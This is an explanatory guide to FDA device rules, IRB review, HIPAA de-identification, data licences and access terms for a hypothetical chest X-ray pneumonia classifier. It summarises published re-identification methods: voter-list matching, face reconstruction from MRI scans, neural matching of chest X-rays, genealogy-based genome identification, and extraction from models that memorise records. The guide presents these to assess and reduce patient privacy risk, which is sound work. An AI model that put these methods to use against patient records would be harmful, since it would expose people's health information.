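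- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a device that takes measurements from the body.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's history or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

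FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on January 29, 2026, gives the agency's current interpretation. X-rays count as medical images, and software that identifies abnormal structures in them fails the condition about images. A pneumonia classifier that analyzes chest X-rays is therefore a device, even if a radiologist checks every result.

Models built from other kinds of hospital data are harder to classify. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but it treats a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and software that analyses that pattern is a device. The FDA also holds that professionals making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning, so software that predicts hospital deaths from near real-time measurements, to let staff step in at once, remains a device. That description would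 fit some of the models that researchers train on intensive-care datasets such as MIMIC-IV, if a developer intended them for bedside use.

The 2026 guidance is more relaxed about software that offers one recommendation instead of a list, and the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and all the other conditions are met. For example, a program may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, but the FDA will regulate a program that analyses the image itself. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the year's revisions kept much of the earlier policy and were not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

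### The NIH position

The NIH office that supports NIH's own IRB extends the rule about specimens to data. It tells researchers they need IRB review if they use machine learning on human data to detect people who might develop a disease, even if all the data are de-identified and the model is still being trained. It explains that the FDA's regulations treat "the data itself as a human subject, like biological specimens".

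The comparison is somewhat persuasive because stored X-rays and stored blood samples both come from patients' care, and developers use both to test how well diagnostic products work. If patients have an interest in how researchers use their anonymous blood samples, it is hard to see why that interest would not extend to their anonymous X-rays.

The regulation's wording gives the office less support. Part 812 refers to specimens, and the FDA's decision support guidance lists "tissue, blood, or other fluids" as examples of specimens and mentions imaging separately. The argument is weaker still for training, because Part 812 covers research to determine whether a device is safe or effective, and a team that is still adjusting a model has no finished device to assess. But the team does measure the model's accuracy many times while adjusting it, so the line between building and testing is not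 sharp.

### Evaluation or investigation

Other institutions treat retrospective work, which uses existing records, as evaluation rather than investigation, and therefore outside the FDA's rules, as long as it cannot affect anyone's care. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, take this distinction from international guidance on medical software, which defines a clinical evaluation as gathering evidence without affecting patients and a clinical investigation as a prospective study that affects their care. WCG, a commercial IRB company, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons, saying that many AI projects may be exempt from review because they reuse existing data or because the data are de-identified.

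WCG's reasons come from the Common Rule, so they do not establish whether FDA rules require review. In a 2012 recommendation that HHS still posts, SACHRP listed the Common Rule's exemptions among the provisions that researchers cannot use in FDA-regulated studies.

The argument from evaluation is better, because the definitions seem to require people to receive something or take part in something, and nobody in an old dataset does either. But the same argument would exempt studies of leftover blood, which don't affect the donor's care either, and the FDA requires an IRB to review those. Part 56 also treats "research", "study" and "clinical investigation" as synonyms, which leaves little room for a separate category of evaluation. Anyone who makes this argument needs to explain why images differ from specimens, and the best available explanation is that the regulation mentions only specimens.

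Institutions have disagreed about this since at least 2012, when a SACHRP recommendation described an investigator using old medical records to compare two arthritis drugs. Some IRBs would call the study exempt, some would review it and waive consent, and others would treat it as an FDA-regulated investigation that needed both review and consent. The committee asked the FDA to state that reviews of old records are not clinical investigations, even when they concern a product's safety. It also asked whether a study can "involve" a product merely by analysing existing data about it, and whether it should matter that the data are identifiable.

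The committee argued mainly that if these studies counted as clinical investigations, researchers would need consent from people they could not reach, and much useful work would stop. The 2023 rule on waivers has largely removed that problem. The stricter reading now requires an application to an IRB, which is far less work than finding 30,000 former patients.

SACHRP later compared AI tools to laboratory tests when discussing the Common Rule. Applied to the FDA's rules, the comparison supports the NIH position, because those rules require IRB review of laboratory tests even when the specimens are anonymous.

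### What the FDA itself has said

The FDA does not appear to have answered the committee's questions. Its 2006 guidance and 2021 letter cover laboratory tests, not studies that use only images or records. A cautious developer can reason from them by analogy, but neither is a ruling on X-rays.

Tamiko Eto, lead author on the paper about streamlining review, attended FDA sessions at a 2021 conference and wrote about them for PRIM&R, a professional association for people who oversee research. She wrote that IRBs had been quick to decide that AI projects were not human-subjects research because applicants presented them as software development, and that many IRBs had more recently wrongly called such projects exempt. She advised checking whether the device rules apply "even if it's just data". This is her understanding after talking to FDA staff and does not bind the agency.

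In December 2025 the FDA stopped requiring that evidence from routine care include confidential information on individual patients, according to Duane Morris' *FDA Releases Updated Guidance on Use of Real-World Evidence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). This makes it easier to support an application with a large database, so developers may more often need to check whether FDA rules require review of de-identified data.

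### The three-stage framework

Eto and colleagues propose that an IRB review an AI project in stages and examine it more closely as the software gets nearer to affecting people. An IRB can use their framework without first deciding exactly when the FDA's rules begin to apply.

Stage 1, discovery, covers building and training a model, usually on old data. The model's output may not influence anyone's care. The IRB considers where the data came from, whether they suit the purpose, and whether the science is sound. Researchers may not claim the tool is useful in practice, and must ask the IRB for a modification before moving to the next stage.

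Stage 2, validation, tests whether the model behaves as intended. People may review or rate the model's outputs, but must not act on them or enter them in a patient's record. The IRB formally decides whether the software is a medical device, and expects an assessment of errors and bias across patient groups.

Stage 3, deployment, begins when the software's outputs influence real decisions in a study. The IRB checks that professionals can override the software, that someone is monitoring its performance against set thresholds, and that there is a plan for switching it off.

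Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*, expect exempt status or expedited review for the discovery stage, expedited review with a device determination for validation, and full-board review for deployment. Calling discovery exempt assumes that the FDA's rules do not apply to it, which is the point in dispute. Eto and colleagues are more cautious and mention the annual review typical of studies under part 56.

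They report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the framework, including the University of Washington, which has built it into its review process. *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), by the MRCT Center and WCG, borrows the three stages but places them after screening questions based on the Common Rule. A reviewer who finds that a project has no human participants is told during screening that it generally does not need IRB review. A project with de-identified data could therefore leave the review process before anyone checks whether FDA rules apply.

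There is very little evidence that the framework improves anything. Eto and colleagues presented it at more than 28 institutions and conferences, asked audiences to work through fictitious cases, and revised it in response to their comments. They quote grateful attendees and report that reviewers felt more confident, but they do not compare decisions, errors, review times or harm to participants with and without the framework. They criticise an earlier pilot in the Veterans Affairs health system for measuring reviewers' attitudes without showing that review outcomes changed, and the same criticism applies to their work.

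The FDA has also withdrawn its version of one of the guidance texts the framework draws on, which covers the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. It did so two months before Eto and colleagues' paper appeared, although the paper describes that guidance as unaffected by changes of administration. The international version still exists, and the FDA's 2026 decision support guidance refers to it. The framework's stages are still a sensible way for an IRB to organise its work, but the IRB should not present them as FDA policy.

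### The pneumonia classifier under each reading

The university found that the pneumonia project is not human-subjects research under the Common Rule. That finding does not cover the FDA's rules, and the classifier is a device because it analyses X-rays. The table shows what each approach would require as the project goes on.

| Step | NIH position | Evaluation view | Three-stage framework |
|---|---|---|---|
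| Training on 100,000 public images | IRB review | No review under FDA rules | Discovery |
| Testing on 5,000 public images | IRB review | No review under FDA rules | Validation for Eto and colleagues, discovery for Longo and colleagues |
| Running silently on a hospital's new patients | IRB review | No review under FDA rules, but the Common Rule may apply | Validation |
| Showing results to doctors in a study | IRB review | IRB review | Deployment |

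The approaches agree once doctors see the results but disagree about all earlier work. Even the framework's supporters would assign the test on 5,000 images to different stages. Eto and colleagues exclude any validation from the discovery stage, while Longo and colleagues allow "preliminary performance benchmarking" in that stage and reserve the next one for live hospital data.

The test is also the part of the project that comes closest to meeting the FDA's definitions. The team wants to know whether its device works, and if it sells the classifier it will probably want to show the FDA the result. Both facts support treating the test as a clinical investigation under parts 50 and 56, but it is doubtful whether the people in the images are subjects. A laboratory that only wanted to publish a paper would have a stronger case for going without review, since it would not intend to submit anything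 to the FDA. However, the NIH office's advice includes no exception for such work.

The pneumonia team should therefore ask its IRB about the FDA's rules before it runs the test, and preferably before it starts training. An IRB reviews research before it begins, so the team could not easily fix a missing review if the FDA later objected to the data. Review would probably be quick, because the test does not affect anyone's care and the IRB could waive consent. If the IRB decides that the FDA's rules do not apply, the team should keep a written record of that decision, separate from the Common Rule finding, with the IRB's reasons and the intended use it relied on. The team can also ask the FDA, which answers questions about whether a product is a device and how its rules apply.

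## Checking how well the data are de-identified

The university found that the pneumonia project is not human-subjects research because nobody on the team could readily identify a patient. But the two source hospitals de-identified the data, perhaps years earlier, so the team should find out which standard they followed, what that standard leaves in the data, and what someone could learn by combining the remaining data with other information.

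In the United States the standard is usually the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which applies to health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, healthcare providers that bill electronically, and contractors who handle patient data for any of them. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (45 CFR 164.514), the current text of the relevant section, gives these organisations two ways to de-identify records. Under Safe Harbor, they remove a fixed list of identifiers. Under expert determination, a specialist assesses the risk that a recipient could identify someone. The Privacy Rule does not limit how anyone uses or shares data de-identified by either method.

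The main official explanation of both methods is *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA. The office notes that the guidance lacks the force of law and accepts that either method leaves a very small but nonzero risk of re-identification.

### Safe Harbor

Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, whether they concern the patient or the patient's relatives, employers or household:

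- names
- geographic areas smaller than a state, with an exception for part of the ZIP code (the US postal code)
- dates more specific than a year, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle and device serial numbers
- web addresses and internet protocol addresses
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints
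- full-face photographs and comparable images
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

A hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area made up of all ZIP codes that begin with those digits. Otherwise it must change the digits to 000. In the 2000 census, 17 three-digit areas had too few people, but the Office for Civil Rights expects hospitals to use the newest census data.

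The rule on dates covers admission, discharge, death and every test, so a chest X-ray from January 14, 2016 is dated only 2016. Anyone over 89 goes into a single category, "90 or older", and the hospital must also remove years that would reveal such an age. If a patient born in 1910 was treated in 2010, the file should give the year of birth as "on or before 1920".

A file also fails if it contains parts of identifiers, such as patients' initials or the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. It can still include sex, race, diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results, the state and the year. Doctors' names can also stay, because the list covers only patients and the people around them.

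Besides removing the listed identifiers, the hospital must have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use what remains to identify a patient. The Office for Civil Rights gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. Another example is a record of an unusually large multiple birth that the press had reported. A hospital also fails this requirement if it knows that the recipient has a table or algorithm for identifying the patients.

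Under this condition, a hospital does not have actual knowledge about its own records merely because it knows of studies in which researchers re-identified similar ones. The Office for Civil Rights explains that Safe Harbor was meant to be simple, and that the office does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has the skills to re-identify records. A hospital can therefore satisfy Safe Harbor without estimating the re-identification risk to the people in its dataset.

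### Expert determination

The expert must find a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information. The rule sets no numerical threshold for this risk and does not require the expert to have a particular academic degree. If the Office for Civil Rights investigates, it looks at the expert's training and experience.

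The test depends on who is expected to receive the data, so the same file might pass for a research group working under contract and fail as an open download. An expert typically asks how stable a detail is, whether outsiders can find it next to a name, and how much it distinguishes one patient from others. A blood glucose result changes from test to test and rarely appears beside a name outside healthcare, whereas a birth date never changes and is in public records. The risk also depends on the price of those records. When the guidance appeared, North Carolina's voter list was free and Wisconsin's cost more than $15,000, so an expert might have judged the same data riskier in North Carolina.

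If the risk is too high, the expert can have the hospital drop a field, delete unusual records or replace exact ages with five-year bands. Some experts certify data for a limited period, because new public data and better computers can raise the risk. When a certificate lapses, the copies already released do not automatically become identifiable, but the hospital should have an expert reassess the data before releasing more.

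Readers of research papers usually learn little about how well the data were de-identified. Kridin, Bieber and colleagues (2026), in *Dupilumab treatment is not associated with changes in lymphoma risk*, studied an eczema drug using TriNetX, a network that pools health records. One of their comparisons covered 14.4 million people. Their ethics statement reports that a qualified expert formally determined that the data met HIPAA's standard, and concludes that the study needed no IRB approval. It does not give the date of the determination, the estimated risk of re-identification or the recipients the expert had in mind. Under HIPAA, the data holder must keep the expert's methods and results and show them to the Office for Civil Rights on request, but recipients have no right to see them. A team that licenses such data should still ask for the expert's methods and results.

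### Limited data sets and codes

A third kind of file, the limited data set, is easy to mistake for de-identified data. The hospital removes 16 direct identifiers, including names and street addresses, but may keep full dates, towns and five-digit ZIP codes. An analyst needs full dates to check whether pneumonia cases rise in a cold week.

| | Safe Harbor | Expert determination | Limited data set |
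|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Year only | As the expert allows | Full dates |
| Location | State, and usually three ZIP digits | As the expert allows | Town, state and full ZIP code |
| Ages over 89 | "90 or older" | As the expert allows | Exact age |
| Does the Privacy Rule still apply? | No | No | Yes |
| Data use agreement | Optional | Optional | Compulsory |

Hospitals may share a limited data set only for research, public health or healthcare operations. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients, and to report any use of the data that the agreement does not allow. HIPAA does not require such an agreement for de-identified data, although a hospital can ask for one.

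De-identified files may carry a code that lets the hospital find a patient again, as long as the hospital does not derive the code from information about the patient and keeps the method secret. A common mistake is to run the medical record number through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a random-looking string of characters. The formula is often public, so a recipient could run every possible record number through it and see which result matches the code. The Office for Civil Rights treats such an unprotected hash as an identifier. It accepts hashed codes under expert determination if the hospital keeps the key to the function secret.

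### The November 2026 HIPAA rule

HHS published a revised Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026, and it takes effect on January 19, 2027 (Government Accountability Office review, *Department of Health and Human Services*). The rule cuts the time a provider has to answer a patient's request for records from 30 days to 15, and sets out how patients can send records to health apps (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Providers have until July 2027 to comply.

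HHS says the rule is meant to give patients easier access, improve the coordination of care and reduce paperwork. It does not list changing the de-identification standard as an aim, and it last amended section 164.514 in 2013. Safe Harbor and expert determination therefore seem very likely to continue as before. A data holder that needs certainty can compare the section's text before and after January 19.

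### A record that is probably unique

Suppose a Safe Harbor file gives each patient's three-digit ZIP area, sex, age in years and diagnoses. The smallest area allowed has just over 20,000 people, or about 10,000 of each sex. If ages are spread evenly over 80 years, about 125 people share any given sex and age.

Now suppose that one of them has a diagnosis that affects 1 person in 1,000. The record is unique in the area if none of the other 124 has the same diagnosis. The probability of that is 0.999 multiplied by itself 124 times:

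0.999^124 ≈ 0.88

So the record has an 88% chance of describing the only such person in the area, and Safe Harbor allows every field in it.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. With a diagnosis that affects 1 person in 100, the chance of being unique falls to about 29%. With the rarer diagnosis in an area of 500,000 people, the chance is only about 4%. But few people live to 88, so an 88-year-old shares their age and sex with far fewer than 125 neighbours. Ordinary diagnoses also become rare in combination. If two unrelated conditions each affect 1 person in 30, about 1 person in 900 has both, and hospital patients often have many more than two.

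Official estimates of uniqueness don't account for diagnoses. The Office for Civil Rights cites an estimate that about 0.04% of US residents have a unique combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code. More than half have a unique combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Safe Harbor's limits on dates and places therefore greatly reduce uniqueness, but they apply only to demographic details.

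### Why uniqueness does not identify anyone

Even when only one person fits a record, an attacker can identify that person only with a source that lists names alongside some of the same details, and a reliable way to match the two. Voter lists contain names, ages and addresses, but not diagnoses. In the example above, a voter list would leave the attacker with about 125 candidates and no way to choose among them.

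A record can also be unique in a dataset without being unique in the population. The Office for Civil Rights describes a file with one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. Someone who matched that record to the first 25-year-old man they found there would be wrong four times out of five.

The most famous re-identification met all of these conditions. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency that insured state employees released their hospital records without names but with date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge and used it to find Governor William Weld's records. In a 2002 paper on anonymity, Sweeney reported that six people in Cambridge had Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. The match alone would have left some doubt,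 because a voter list omits unregistered people, but newspapers had reported Weld's illness. Safe Harbor, which came later, would have removed the day and month of birth and the last two digits of the ZIP code.

Someone who re-identifies a patient in Safe Harbor data is more likely to be an acquaintance than a stranger. A neighbour, employer or former spouse may know that a 61-year-old man had a rare lung disease and which hospital treated him. If the hospital's data are public and only one record fits, the acquaintance can read the rest of his record, including any psychiatric diagnosis or HIV test. The record only has to be unique among the hospital's patients, because the acquaintance already knows he was one of them. Everyone who downloads MIMIC-IV knows that its patients went to one Boston hospital.

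### Clinical notes

HIPAA's list of identifiers applies to free text as well as to the columns of a table, but identifiers are much harder to find in text. The Office for Civil Rights gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio. It also describes an intake note containing only "Newark, NJ", which might be the patient's home, the place of an accident or the address of a previous doctor, and the hospital may leave it in.

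Hospitals use software to remove names from notes because nobody can read millions of notes by hand. The software tends to miss misspelled names, nicknames and surnames that are also ordinary words. Even if a program catches 99% of identifiers, a set of 100,000 notes with ten identifiers each will still contain 10,000 of them, and nearly one note in ten will have at least one. Some data holders therefore replace the names they find with invented ones, so that a reader cannot tell which names are real.

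Even perfect software of this kind would leave in details of a patient's life that are not names or numbers. For example, a note may describe a patient who fell from the roof of a church during a storm, or who cares for a brother injured in a well-known crash. The hospital must remove such details only if they count as unique characteristics or if it actually knows that they would identify the patient.

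Language models make it easier to identify patients from such details. Someone trying to do this once had to read each note and guess which facts might appear in a local newspaper. A model can now read thousands of notes, pick out the unusual facts and search for them. The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators doubt whether the Common Rule's definition of identifiability still protects people, partly because AI makes re-identification easier. Re-identification still requires a public source that names the patient, so the patients most exposed are those whose illness or accident made the news, or who wrote about it online.

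### Head scans, chest X-rays and genomes

A CT or MRI scan of the head records the skin as well as the brain, so ordinary software can turn it into a picture of the patient's face. In a 2019 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tested whether such pictures can identify people. They photographed 84 volunteers, built faces from the same people's MRI scans, and gave both to commercial face-recognition software. The software ranked the right person first for 70 of the 84 (83%). Searching millions of photographs instead of 84 would produce more false matches. Even so, the result suggests that a head scan can be one of the images "comparable" to a full-face photograph that Safe Harbor bans. Many data holders now blur or cut away the face before they release head scans.

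The shapes of the ribs, heart and collarbones on a chest X-ray differ from person to person and change slowly. Kai Packhäuser and colleagues, writing in *Scientific Reports* in 2022, trained a neural network on the NIH chest X-rays to predict whether two images came from the same patient. It was right about 95.6% of the time, even when the images were taken years apart. In a second test, they used the network to search for other images of the same patient, starting from a single image. The top-ranked result was correct in more than 99% of searches.

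This experiment matters to the pneumonia team because its training images resemble the NIH set. The network matched images of the same patient but did not identify anyone by name. To name a patient, an attacker would need an X-ray they already knew belonged to that person, such as one the patient had posted online or an insurer had on file. They could then find the patient's other images and disease labels in the public set. Few outsiders hold named chest X-rays, but hospitals, insurers and the companies that store images for them hold millions.

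X-rays can also contain ordinary identifiers. Some machines print the patient's name or the date into the picture, where software that cleans only the attached data will miss it. An implant may show a serial number, and a necklace may spell out a name.

Genomes are the clearest case of data that belong to one person but come without a name. Safe Harbor's list does not mention genetic sequences, and the Common Rule does not count a genome without a name as readily identifiable either. UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, tells its researchers that its IRB struggles with whether genomes are identifiable. In 2013 Melissa Gymrek and colleagues showed in *Science* how an outsider could identify people from their sequences. In many societies men inherit both a surname and a Y chromosome from their fathers, so the team compared markers on the Y chromosome with public genealogy websites, where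 people had posted the same markers beside their surnames. They then narrowed the search using age and state. They identified nearly 50 people who had taken part in public sequencing projects, many of them relatives of the men whose surnames they had found.

### Data that models memorise

If a model memorises individual records during training, sharing it can disclose patient data. This is why the makers of MIMIC want limits on sharing models trained on its records.

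In 2021, Eric Lehman and colleagues tested whether a language model trained on hospital notes could be made to reveal which name went with which illness. They took notes from an earlier version of MIMIC, filled the gaps left by de-identification with invented names, and trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on the completed notes. Simple methods failed to extract the information, though they warned that more sophisticated ones might work. BERT was small by today's standards and poor at producing long passages of text, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

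*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests to separate memorisation from ordinary prediction in models trained on structured health records, such as diagnosis codes and test results. A model that predicts kidney trouble for a patient with long-standing diabetes may only have learned what usually happens to such patients, but one that gives a rare diagnosis that nothing else in the record suggests may be repeating its training data. An attacker generally has to supply part of a patient's record to extract the rest. Someone who already has a dozen dated test results probably works at the hospital and can look up the record directly.

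The pneumonia classifier poses much less risk than either kind of model because it returns only a score for each image. An attacker might at most work out whether a particular X-ray was in the training set, which anyone can already check by downloading the set. The concern is more serious when a team trains a text-generating model on controlled-access records and then publishes the model.

### Laboratory results and known cases

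In the experiments above, researchers set out to show what was possible. They chose favourable data, and some built the list of names themselves. Their results show that removing identifiers does not make a record permanently anonymous, but not how often anyone identifies patients in practice.

Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed published re-identification attacks in *PLoS ONE* in 2011 and found 14. On average, researchers had re-identified about a quarter of all records and about a third of health records, but most of the studies were small and the estimates were very uncertain. Only two attacks used data de-identified to an existing standard, and only one of those used health data. In that test, a team working for HHS tried to match about 15,000 records that met HIPAA's standard against commercial data and correctly identified two people, or 0.013%.

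That figure is the best evidence that HIPAA's standard works, but it comes from a single test about 15 years ago, before current language models and the growth in the personal data that companies sell. Even at that low rate, someone with similar resources could identify about 49 of the 364,627 patients in MIMIC-IV, though the rate may not hold for that dataset.

There are few known cases of malicious re-identification. SACHRP told HHS in 2004 that there had been "few, if any" reported compromises of privacy under the Common Rule's older standard, according to a letter posted by HHS. The committee was arguing for looser rules under HIPAA at the time, so it had reason to stress this. HIPAA does not require anyone to report the re-identification of de-identified data, and a patient whose employer had read their record would probably never find out. The number of known cases could therefore be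 low because malicious re-identification is rare or because it goes undetected. If it were common, though, some cases would probably have reached the courts or the press.

In practice, most protection comes from controls on who has the data, and these fail when a file leaks. For example, someone offered UK Biobank data for sale in April 2026, and any buyers would not have signed UK Biobank's access agreement.

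### The duty to re-examine identifiability

When the government revised the Common Rule, it first proposed treating all biospecimens, even those without names, as human subjects. This would have required consent for most research on them. It did not propose the same for data. The final rule dropped the idea after researchers objected, but it requires the departments that adopted it to keep reviewing the meaning of "identifiable".

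Under 46.102(e)(7), the departments must consult experts, including experts in data matching and re-identification, and re-examine the definitions of identifiable private information and identifiable biospecimens. According to UNC-Chapel Hill, they had to do this within one year and must repeat it at least every four years. They must also assess which technologies can produce identifiable information from data that seem anonymous. According to the 2017 Federal Register notice, whole genome sequencing was expected to be among the first technologies they considered.

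Even counting from January 2019, when institutions had to comply with the revised rule, the first review was due by January 2020 and the second by January 2024. No department appears to have published the result of either. An April 2026 Congressional Research Service overview of problems with the rule described the duty but mentioned no completed review. The departments may have held discussions without publishing anything, but IRBs cannot use the results of an unpublished review.

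As a result, IRBs still apply the definition from the 2017 revision. Each IRB decides for itself whether face recognition or language models have made a kind of data readily identifiable, so two boards can reach different conclusions about the same dataset.

### The "theater of anonymity"

In *Our Theater of Anonymity*, Meeder and Doerr (2025) argue that de-identification has become a performance. Meeder manages research administration at a New York hospital, and Doerr works for a non-profit that shares biomedical data. They say researchers increasingly recognise that almost all data could be re-identified, yet review boards still judge risk by whether a file contains identifiers. Technical defences, such as keeping the data on a secure server or adding noise to results, also limit research.

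Meeder and Doerr have two further objections, which would hold even if de-identification worked perfectly. Under the Common Rule, boards weigh a study's benefits to society but only its risks to individuals, so they may approve a study that could harm a whole community without considering that harm. And some people, such as families affected by a rare disease, would accept less privacy in return for more research, but the rule does not require anyone to ask them. Meeder and Doerr want boards to spend less effort on identifiers and more on finding out what the affected communities would accept.

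Meeder and Doerr's claim that "almost all data" can be re-identified is the weakest part of the argument. They report no experiments of their own, and the claim is true only in the sense that most detailed records are unique. To identify someone, an attacker also needs a list of names and a way to match it to the records. In the one test of HIPAA-standard health data that El Emam and colleagues found, attackers who had both correctly identified two people in 15,000. Removing names also protects patients from the most common danger, that a colleague, a thief or a curious student opens the file and sees someone they know.

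Their criticism of boards is stronger. HIPAA's Safe Harbor does not require anyone to estimate risk, and there is no agreement on whether a face reconstructed from an MRI scan makes a person's identity "readily" ascertainable under the Common Rule. A board that looks only for names will treat a table of ages and blood pressures the same as 100,000 clinical notes, though the notes are far more likely to identify someone. The sensible response is to keep removing identifiers but judge the remaining risk by the type of data, who can get access to it, and what other data they could match it with. The objection about communities needs a different remedy, because de-identification cannot address it.

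### What the pneumonia team can check

The team should first find out how each source hospital de-identified its images. The method is usually in the dataset's documentation. The word "de-identified" alone is not enough, since people sometimes use it for a limited data set, which requires a data use agreement under HIPAA. If the documentation cites an expert determination, the team should ask when the expert made it and for which recipients.

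The team should then look at the data. Text-detection software can scan all 105,000 images for printed names and dates in a few hours, and someone can check the images it flags. The team should also read the column headings of the accompanying tables, look for exact dates and ages over 89, and delete fields it does not need. It should keep age and sex, which it will need to check whom the images represent. If it finds a name, it should stop using that image, tell the data holder and the university's human-subjects office, and not share the file.

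The team could use a network like Packhäuser's to check whether any patient appears in both the training and test sets, since that overlap would make the classifier look more accurate than it is. This would be reasonable because it links anonymous images to each other and not to names. But some data terms forbid any attempt to link records, so the team should read the terms before it starts. It should not match the images against news stories, social media or the university hospital's own archive, because any of these could turn the project into human-subjects research.

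Finally, the team should add a short note to the record of its Common Rule finding. The note should state the de-identification method for each dataset, the checks the team ran, the results and the date. It should also commit the team to repeating the assessment if it adds a new kind of data, such as radiology reports. Adding reports would improve the labels, but their free text can contain names and stories that removal software misses.

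## Checking consent, licences and access terms

The pneumonia project falls outside the Common Rule, and HIPAA places no limits on how a recipient uses properly de-identified data. The team could still break a contract, infringe a licence, or use the images in ways the patients never agreed to. Before training the model, it should find out what the patients were asked, what the licence and any data use agreement allow, and whether the files really came from the source named on the download page.

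### What the patients agreed to

People who join All of Us agree to broad use of their anonymised data in biomedical research, and Li and colleagues included only those who had also consented to share their health records. The hospital's IRB waived consent for MIMIC-IV, so its patients had no such choice. Because there is no consent form to check, the access agreement is the best guide to the uses the hospital intended.

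Consent can also restrict reuse. When a university deposits genetic data with NIH, it states what the participants' consent allows. Some datasets are open to any research, some only to research on one disease, and some only to not-for-profit users. A team allowed to use a dataset only for diabetes research would break the terms by training a cancer model on it.

Ignoring such limits can cause harm even if nobody identifies a participant. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to Arizona State University researchers for what they believed was diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. In 2010 the university paid 41 members a total of $700,000 and returned the samples.

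Consent may soon matter more for open datasets. In a December notice, NIH (2025) proposed that researchers it supports share certain human data only under access controls, including personal health data, genomic data and images of the face or head. An institution could release such data openly if participants had explicitly consented and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a federal law or international agreement allowed open release. A website that only asks users to register would not count as controlled access.

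The proposal would not require controls on data shared before it took effect, so the NIH chest X-rays could stay open. But a hospital with NIH funding and a waiver of consent probably could not openly release a similar new dataset, because it would not have its patients' consent to open sharing.

### Licences

A licence is a permission that a data owner publishes for anyone who meets its conditions, whereas a data use agreement binds the person or institution that accepts it. Creative Commons licences are the most familiar. The attribution licence (CC BY) allows any use with credit, licences marked "NC" rule out commercial use, and those marked "ND" forbid sharing altered versions.

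*Glucose-ML* (Prioleau, Lu and Cui, 2025) brings together ten public datasets of continuous glucose monitor readings. Five require a data use agreement. The paper reports that most of the other five, which are open, have a suitable licence, but by its own count three of them have none, one from Chile and two from Shanghai.

A missing licence does not put data in the public domain. Copyright owners keep their rights unless they give them up. However, US copyright does not protect facts, so a table of glucose readings may have little protection. A company that wants to sell a product built with such data should ask the owner for written permission, since its customers and investors will probably ask to see it.

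A non-commercial licence probably allows a university team to train a model for a paper, but probably not to sell that model later. Lawyers disagree about whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as an altered version of the data. The simplest course is to leave non-commercial data out of any model that might become a product.

### PhysioNet's agreement

Anyone who wants MIMIC-IV must accept PhysioNet's agreement for credentialed data. They promise not to share access, not to try to identify any patient or institution, and to report anything in the data that might identify one. They may use the data only for lawful scientific research, and PhysioNet's companion licence repeats the limit to scientific research. If they openly publish results, they must also contribute the code used to produce them to a repository open to researchers. These duties continue after the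 agreement ends.

Adu Bonsu shows how to publish under these terms. The analysis code and data-extraction queries are on Zenodo, a public archive, but the patient records are not.

MIMIC's data use agreement allows researchers to train models, since that is an ordinary research use. It has no clause on releasing the weights, but MIMIC's developers ask that models trained on the data be shared only under the same agreement. A careful team would follow that request, particularly if the model generates text.

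The agreement is least clear about commercial use. It does not exclude companies, and companies do scientific research. But users promise to use the data for research "and no other" purpose, and selling a product trained on the data seems hard to reconcile with that promise. A team planning commercial use should get a written answer from PhysioNet before it starts.

In *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), PhysioNet said that its data use agreement forbids sending data to companies such as OpenAI, but suggested particular services, including OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure with human review switched off. *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), also from PhysioNet, no longer endorses any service and strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own computers. A team that still uses a cloud service must make sure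 that the provider does not keep the data, train on them or let its staff read them.

The 2025 position is hard to apply because it repeats that the agreement prohibits sending data through an outside company's interface, then lists conditions for doing so. It also warns that services advertising "zero data retention" may still log or cache the data, and advises against any service whose practices a researcher cannot fully verify. Few researchers can verify how a cloud company handles its logs, so a local model is the safe choice in practice.

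### NIH's rules on generative models

NIH has gone further than PhysioNet, but only for generative AI and controlled-access human genomic data. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on such data, including its weights, as a derivative of the data. Approved users may train such a model if NIH has approved that use. They may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and must not keep it after the project closes, though they can apply for renewal. Pasting the data into a public chatbot breaks the terms.

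The notice lists training among the activities that may disclose data and so violate the agreement, but a later paragraph allows approved training. That paragraph is more specific and is the one to follow.

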